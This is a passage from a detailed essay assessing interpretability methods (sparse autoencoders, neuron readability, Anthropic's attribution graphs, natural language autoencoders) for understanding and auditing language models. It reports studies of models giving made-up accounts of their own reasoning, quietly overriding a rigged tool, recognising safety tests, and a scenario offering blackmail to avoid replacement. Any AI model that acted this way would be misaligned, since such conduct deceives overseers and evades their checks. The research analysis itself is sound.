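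One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. When a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, the ordinary SAE's strongest features were about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged version's strongest feature was about incorrect answers in number puzzles. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn in 77 percent of cases. However, they were worse for picking out the right turn among ten, with 74 percent accuracy compared with 95 percent for the ordinary features.

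The defence is convincing, but only for a weaker claim. A badly labelled feature can still prompt a good question, and the label does little harm if someone then tests the hypothesis in another way. The judge's preference measures plausibility more than faithfulness. A discovery tool also cannot show that a model has no deceptive features, because an SAE that recovers only a fraction of the model's features would sometimes find none even when they exist.

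### Judging interpretability by its uses

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind wrote that they thought progress towards reverse engineering whole networks had been disappointing and that the field had lacked a way to notice. They proposed starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. A task might be to uncover a goal that someone has secretly trained into a model. If reading the model's answers or asking it questions works as well as a technique that examines its activations, the technique's added complexity is not justified.

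This would have shown much sooner that SAEs are weak detectors. The objection is that success at a task does not prove understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted commas whenever it was wrong, would pass a test of whether it improves people's decisions. The deception probes in von Klinski and colleagues' study looked excellent until the test changed. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal that same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

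How much this matters depends on how closely the task resembles the situation people care about. In filtering harmful requests, the resemblance is close, and a probe that works can be retested regularly. But no one can test in advance how a much more capable model with reasons to hide its aims would behave. In that case, an account of the mechanism would be more useful than a record of past successes, though the pragmatists can fairly reply that nobody has such an account yet.

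### Are the neurons readable after all?

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata questions whether the dictionaries were needed. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are readable as they are and that he and others misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata now interprets the neuron for cat faces and car fronts as a detector for V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he later clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. He has also reconsidered the car detector whose signal spread into dog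 neurons, the main example of superposition in *Zoom In*. If the network were storing the car signal in those neurons, a later part of the network should recover it, but he finds none that does.

His strongest evidence is an experiment on the image network InceptionV1. He made ordinary improvements to its architecture but kept its size and training data the same, and between 99 and 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable. Earlier he had found almost none that were. If neurons had mixed unrelated things because the network lacked room, the mixtures should have remained, since the network was no larger. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, but did not mix unrelated things.

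He offers a preliminary audit of an open language model, Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each side, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A neuron that looks like a mixture has often expanded its function during training. For example, one that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

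As Cammarata himself says, these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes, and they are hard to compare with older ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7 percent in his OpenAI project in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but warns that the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison. Nanda said the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

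The looseness is a problem because people easily find a common theme once they have seen the examples, so a theme also has to predict new cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests this on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy. However, the comparison passages were random text. If a neuron fires on Colorado, even the vague description "American places" would do well in this test.

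In their harder simulation test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. They also found that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's average prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9 percent, so strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe, account for most of the neurons' effect on predictions. However, an average can hide rare behaviour, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

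*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had also reported, before the essay, that neurons in the MLP blocks give as sparse a description as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is polysemantic by its inputs, because it fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but its output has one meaning because it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. Counting by output makes sense for someone who wants to know what a neuron does, but a person who sees this neuron fire still cannot tell which John the text was about.

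In practice, neurons have some of the same limits as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and using them doesn't require anyone to train and justify a dictionary.

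The new evidence also concerns only MLP neurons and does not make the individual numbers in the residual stream readable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the companies knows whether the findings hold for commercial models with unpublished designs.

Nanda also worries that even correct descriptions of individual neurons could miss what the neurons do together. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. To discover this, someone would have to trace what the model does with the combination.

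## Attribution graphs of a commercial model

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how features combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the output. The graph describes a second network that imitates Claude, so the researchers have to check whether the description also holds for Claude itself.

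### Building a readable substitute

SAE features describe the activations at one place, but not how they give rise to the features at the next, because the MLP block in between is nonlinear. A transcoder avoids this problem. It reads what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, using a few active features from a large dictionary, so it can take the block's place. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths a^ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

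a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The team had left out prompts that were very easy for the original model, but the gap is still large, partly because errors in early layers compound in later ones.

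To study a particular prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model. At every layer and token, the team adds back the CLT's error as a fixed term, and it holds the attention weights and the normalisation (a rescaling step) at their values in the original model. The outputs now match the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that the explanation is right. They match only because the error terms absorb everything the CLT misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

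With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. A feature s with strength a_s contributes

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

to feature t, where w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with strength 2 and a connection of 1.5 adds 3 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature with strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2, and an error term subtracts 1. The total is 4, and the graph shows where each part came from.

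Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes but keeps about 80 percent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they change these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

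### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or by using a memorised link between the two cities.

Lindsey and colleagues' graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and both sets of features together promote "Austin". The other route connects "Dallas" to "Austin" directly.

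The team tested the two-step route by suppressing groups of features in Haiku. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. The team then drew a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and took the "California" features from it. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California" instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

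This is good evidence that Haiku has an internal state that stands for Texas and uses it to choose the answer. As with the edited Othello boards, a random disturbance would have been unlikely to produce exactly the predicted answer. The team had also chosen its labels and groups before measuring the effects.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they appear. The team holds part of the network at precalculated values during an intervention, which can guarantee in advance that one feature directly affects the next. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects come "for free" and that the real test is what happens further along in the network. The change from Austin to Sacramento is therefore more informative than the weakening of "Texas" after the team suppresses "Dallas".

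The interventions also used unnatural strengths. Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They often activated inserted features well above their usual level. Ameisen and colleagues call the choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the extra strength makes up for the rest. The swap therefore shows that the Texas route can determine the answer, but not how much that route contributes in an ordinary run, when the shortcut is also active.

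Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because it tests predictions on the original model. If the substitute misdescribed Claude, it would tend to predict effects that fail to appear. But the features the researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld consider the problem of explaining a substitute "reduced and not removed". That seems fair for Dallas, where the prediction was specific and came true, but it would be too generous for a graph that nobody had tested on the original model.

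### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way children learn at school. In the graph, one group of features estimates the sum and ends with a feature for "near 92". Another group handles only the last digits. It includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

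When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method is correct, but the graph for the conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that it cannot report on.

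The interventions support the explanation in the graph. Suppressing the features for the last digits left the approximate sum mostly intact, whereas in the school method the tens depend on whether there is a 1 to carry. Error terms could still hide further calculation. The exact answers are harder to explain than the general pattern. When the team suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

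Labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because the team could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This exposed many mistakes in labels based only on example passages. For instance, they had mislabeled the feature for "6 plus 9" as one for sums ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal, are presumably worse, and nobody can check those against a complete table.

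The corrected label also fit the feature's activity outside arithmetic problems. The feature was active when Haiku predicted 1995 as the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

A plausible explanation does more harm when it conceals a bad method. In another experiment, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it got this value by dividing the user's 4 by 5, and changing the user's answer changed the written steps to match. Someone who read only those steps would have mistaken them for an independent check. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial and that they already had a clear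 guess about the result.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even they explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

One cause of failure is error terms, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. If Ana's bank used an attribution graph to trace her rejection, her postcode could also act through an error term and never appear under a readable label.

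Newer transcoders have the same problem. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the words of the prompt rather than to an error term. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average score of 0.617 over 100 prompts for its improved design, which leaves about 38 percent of the influence unexplained.

Fixing the attention weights causes a different gap. Asked when the Second World War ended and given three possible years, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option was active at B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. For a sentence that repeats a name, the graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to that earlier text. Earlier work on induction heads could explain that, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is arguably a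 step backwards in this respect.

Grouping features by hand adds a subjective step. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a box labelled "say during" has to combine several narrower features. The automatic grouping methods they tried were not good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic method to reduce this work. A practised reader usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, plus time for the interventions. Šekrst and Geld object that this is too slow for a model that people use billions of times a day. It is still practical for checking a few important cases, and Anthropic has since used attribution graphs to check English explanations generated by another method.

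Lindsey and colleagues advise against relying on the graphs for safety audits yet. They think the method has a very significant chance of missing the dangerous part of a computation, so failing to find a problem should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

### When the substitute takes another route

A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's outputs, but its training doesn't force it to compute them the way the MLP does. Ameisen and colleagues say that even perfect predictions on the training data would not rule out a different mechanism. Across 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was a respectable 0.72. But when they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two diverged more with every layer, so long chains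 of features are less reliable than short ones.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network whose true mechanism is known. Its makers set the weights by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

in two steps. The first layer works out the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly without using a single feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one for each of the four inputs that make the expression true and others for the false cases. An attribution graph based on this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, although the real network fails if one cuts the connection between its layers.

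The paper attributes these shortcuts to the sparsity penalty used in training. Activating another feature in a later layer raises the penalty substantially, while letting an active feature write to one more layer barely raises it. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, showed no such imbalance in an otherwise matched setup. The paper calls this indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

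If the CLT is in fact biased towards shortcuts, it would tend to hide the Texas step in the Dallas graph, so finding that step anyway is somewhat reassuring. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is more suspect, because the CLT could have exaggerated it.

A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The authors replied that two ways of multiplying can give the same answer on every input and still be different computations. Both have a point, but interventions can distinguish between mechanisms when ordinary inputs cannot. If the Dallas graph had left out Texas, a researcher would have wrongly expected the answer to stay the same when Texas was replaced with California inside the model.

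Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode describe a similar Dallas prompt on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The graph again had a Texas step as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin. This makes it less likely that either route is an artifact of one transcoder, although the replication used the same basic approach.

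Other results agree less well with earlier research. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. According to the joint report, some features were active only for years ending in a number close to 11, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. These findings differ somewhat from those of an earlier circuit analysis. The features are probably this narrow because the transcoder was trained to be sparse.

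There is evidence that language models add numbers by arranging them along a helix and using something like trigonometry, while the graphs show lookup tables. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are broadly compatible, because the helix also combines approximate size with exact last digits. The joint report is more critical, saying that transcoders can "shatter" such a geometric structure into separate features, even if they match the model's output on every prompt. It also describes a graph as a trace of one run, so a graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but a general account of how it adds any two numbers requires comparing many runs.

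## Activations translated into sentences

Attribution graphs are slow to read, and SAE features need labels before anyone can use them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces English sentences directly. It is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which Anthropic had already used to audit its commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Sentences about what a model is thinking are easy to read and therefore easy to believe, so the team's checks on them are important.

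### From an activation to a text and back

The verbaliser and reconstructor that make up an NLA both start as copies of the target model, the one the researchers want to understand. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, with the activation h in place of one word's embedding. It writes four or five short text snippets, z. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z, and a final linear step turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z). The verbaliser doesn't receive the conversation, so anything it writes about the conversation must come from h or from guesswork.

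An untrained copy writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation from a later layer in place of a word. The team therefore began with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe each truncated text. They then trained the verbaliser to produce that description from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description.

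Claude's instructions for these descriptions were to imagine what a language model must be thinking about at that point in the text to predict the next word, not just to summarise the text. For a passage of Korean history that broke off in the middle of "Joseon", Claude wrote that the dynasty's name needed completing and that the style was that of a formal chronicle. Claude had not seen any activations, so the verbaliser learned to write what sound like reports on a model's thinking by imitating another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

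Reinforcement learning follows. Each explanation earns the reward

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²,

which is higher the closer the rebuilt activation comes to the original. For the open models, the verbaliser writes a group of explanations for the same activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Meanwhile the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild h from whatever the verbaliser currently writes.

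This reward does not require readable English, so training could produce a private code that works perfectly between the two models. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the team subtracts a penalty from the reward (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The explanations are fluent because of the warm start and the penalty, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

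### What the reconstruction score leaves out

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many activations. If always returning h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and an NLA that always returned h̄ would score 0.

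The warm start alone explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80%. The reconstructions therefore miss 20 to 40% of the variance. Nobody knows what the missing part contains, and a rare but dangerous intention might account for very little variance. Each NLA also reads only one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.

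A high score also doesn't require any insight into how the model processes a text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on the open model Qwen3-8B. One of their NLAs, which read 12 neighbouring activations at once, scored about 0.8, but its explanations contained, on average, a run of 11 tokens copied from the text. For their standard NLA, the copied runs were about three tokens long. The comparison does not carry over exactly to Claude, but the 12-token score is a useful baseline because a reader of the transcript already has those tokens.

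### Editing the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. One example was a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had found with attribution graphs that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhyme before it starts the second line. On Opus 4.6, the NLA's explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits, and the model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

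To test whether this plan mattered, the team rewrote the explanation so that every rabbit became a mouse, "habit" became "house" and the carrots became cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Other endings were less coherent, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

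This test does intervene on the target model, but it is lenient. Since the edited text was about a mouse, the added direction might promote the word "mouse" without affecting any plan. A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently did on Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Perhaps the NLA for Opus reads the wrong layer for this purpose, as the team suggests.

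Another edit avoids the problem with the word "mouse". The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for a single system prompt token and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did. The edit did not name the new answer, so the model had to use the changed information. However, the original behaviour depends on the size of the promised reward, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

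Šekrst and Geld read this result more modestly and suggest that the added direction may work like an extra sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the experiment shows that the state influences the answer, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions, or just a tendency towards one kind of number, because all three would respond to the steering in the same way.

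In another case, the evidence came from an attribution graph. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 in advance and went back to it. The graph supported this account, since a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question and outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

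The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team interpreted this as the model noticing the mismatch, not planning to deceive. That may well be right, but the graph confirmed only the arithmetic. The mention of deception, which is the part an auditor would worry about, has no support apart from the NLA.

The most useful finding concerned an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the response, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian answer. This made the team suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Anyone with access could see the fault in those examples.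 The explanations helped the team find it, whether or not every sentence in them was true.

### Hidden codes and invented details

If the explanations relied on a private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor, rewording them should destroy the information they carry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising the explanations or removing their contradictions lowered it much more, but these changes also remove content.

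An independent draft, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), reports much the same for an NLA trained on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When another model rewrote an explanation without changing its meaning, the reconstruction typically moved only 2 percent of the way towards the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. In 5 percent of cases it moved more than a quarter of the way, and nothing in the wording of those rewrites showed why. So the explanations seem to carry most of their information in ordinary English.

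An explanation written in ordinary English can still be false. The explanation for the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Another explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations. They found a substantial rate of confabulation, which stayed roughly flat throughout training while the reconstructions improved.

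This flat line is evidence that better reconstruction does not require truer statements, since false ones should otherwise have become rarer. The team also deleted individual claims from explanations to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the topic worsened it more than removing unrelated false claims. Both patterns were too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

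The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and distrust the details. Statements about the general topic were right more often than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. These rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody can check a claim about what the model intends that way, so applying the same rules to it is an assumption.

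Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the false claims by adding a reward for the last 50 rounds of training. The reward came from a judge model that checked each explanation against the text and its likely continuations. The checkable claims became considerably more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations avoided false claims by becoming vague and hedged. The reward also left out claims about the model's inner state, which the judge could not check, so it did not address the claims people most want from an NLA.

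### Does the model know it is in a test?

Safety tests rely on a model behaving as it would in ordinary use, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

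Because nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly.

Anthropic first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate of 16 percent for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26 percent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent for conversations on Claude.ai.

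They also steered the model by taking the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt, then adding or subtracting that difference at every layer. NLA-measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it on all six evaluations they tried.

Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a formal exam question about an unknown compound became a chatty message from someone who had just made one in the lab. Awareness was the same or lower on the rewritten prompts in every evaluation, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

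The percentages depend heavily on how the team counted. For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had an automated grader look for signs of awareness. One flagged explanation was enough for the whole transcript to count as aware. If each explanation has a probability p of being flagged by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of innocent transcripts that count as aware is

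1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

| Mistakes per explanation | Innocent transcripts counted as aware |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 3% | 78% |

Two of the authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent. If the remaining 3 percent were all false alarms and this rate held everywhere, 78 percent of innocent transcripts would count as aware. The real rate must be much lower, at least for ordinary text, because the grader flagged only two of 50 internal coding sessions (4 percent), which corresponds to about 0.08 percent per explanation. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the mistakes came from the subject of the conversation and were not independent.

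The team used this 4 percent rate as an approximate noise floor. Awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. But the 4 percent comes from only two cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. A result of 6 percent could therefore easily be noise, while the 26 percent on SWE-bench probably isn't.

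A more basic problem is what counts as awareness. One published example is an explanation that mentions "MMLU-style question conventions", a reference to a well-known set of exam questions. A model can recognise the format of an exam without believing that anyone is testing it, just as a teacher can when a pupil asks for help with homework. Šekrst and Geld make this objection to all three experiments. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also be more common in evaluations, and the realistic rewrites would weaken it too. The steering experiment has a related weakness. It adds a direction taken from a prompt about testing, so a working verbaliser should mention testing whatever the model believes.

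The best reply is that on three alignment evaluations, subtracting the direction also reduced how often the model itself wrote that it was in a test. Whatever the direction stands for, it seems to influence whether the model says it is being tested. But this does not show that the model believed it was in a test in transcripts where it didn't say so.

In the blackmail test, unlike in the others, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected awareness. This is partly because the 50 sampled tokens were a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. But sampling cannot explain why even the explanations of tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention awareness. An auditor should therefore not take the NLA's failure to detect awareness as evidence that a model was unaware of the test.

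Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard the measure as suitable for comparing evaluations or conditions, but not for estimating how strongly a model believes something. For example, it can help show which of two versions of a test looks more artificial to the model. They also considered asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but the model might then notice clues it had missed at the time, or it might lie.

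### Naming a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld think the problem starts with the training objective. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it. In their invented example, an explanation lists apologetic words that activate the state, then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The word list alone may be enough to identify the activation, so the remark about bad news, which describes what the state does, could be missing or wrong without lowering the score.

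If Ana's bank used an NLA on the model assessing her application, the NLA might produce "consumer loan, suburban applicant, the model is weighing her debts". The loan type and the suburb could be enough for a good reconstruction. The description would then score just as well even if the model had not used her debts and had rejected her because of her postcode.

Words about a state's role can affect the reconstruction, as the change from "reward" to "penalty" did. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that such words are scored by how much closer they move the rebuilt vector to the original, not by whether they are true. They find the same pattern in the deletion experiment, where false claims close to the topic helped the reconstruction more than distant ones.

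They compare this with chain of thought, the reasoning many language models write before answering. When researchers cut this reasoning short or inserted errors into it, the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, models followed a misleading hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Training rewarded the right answer, not an accurate account of how the model reached it. NLA training likewise rewards good reconstruction rather than accuracy.

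The comparison is fair, though each kind of text has an advantage over the other. A model takes its own written reasoning as input as it continues, so those steps can be part of the computation, whereas the target model never receives the verbaliser's text. But a deceptive model has a reason to write misleading steps, while the verbaliser is rewarded for encoding the activation completely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that it may therefore describe even a deceptive target model honestly.

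Šekrst and Geld reply that a sincere report can still be wrong. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005), people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice separately.

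The objection holds against reconstruction as a test of truth, and the fact that the rate of false claims stayed flat supports it. It is weaker against the best case studies, which do not rely on the reconstruction score. Steering with the edited explanations tested a prediction on the target model, much as the swap from Texas to California did. But that evidence covers only the edited states, not the thousands of other explanations an audit produces.

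Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for rhymes and arithmetic but not for hidden aims, which there may be no other way to check. That seems somewhat too strong, since an explanation about a hidden aim can still lead to an experiment or to a faulty training file. But they are right that the checks are weakest where an error would do the most harm. They propose changing the clause about a state's role, checking whether the reconstruction changes, and if so steering the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. They would mark a clause as unverified if changing it left the reconstruction the same.

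They also object to how Anthropic presented the method. The announcement is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and news reports repeated the idea. Anthropic says in the same announcement that the explanations can be wrong and that its researchers look for independent confirmation, but a reader who remembers only the subtitle will expect more than the tests support.

### Asking an activation a question

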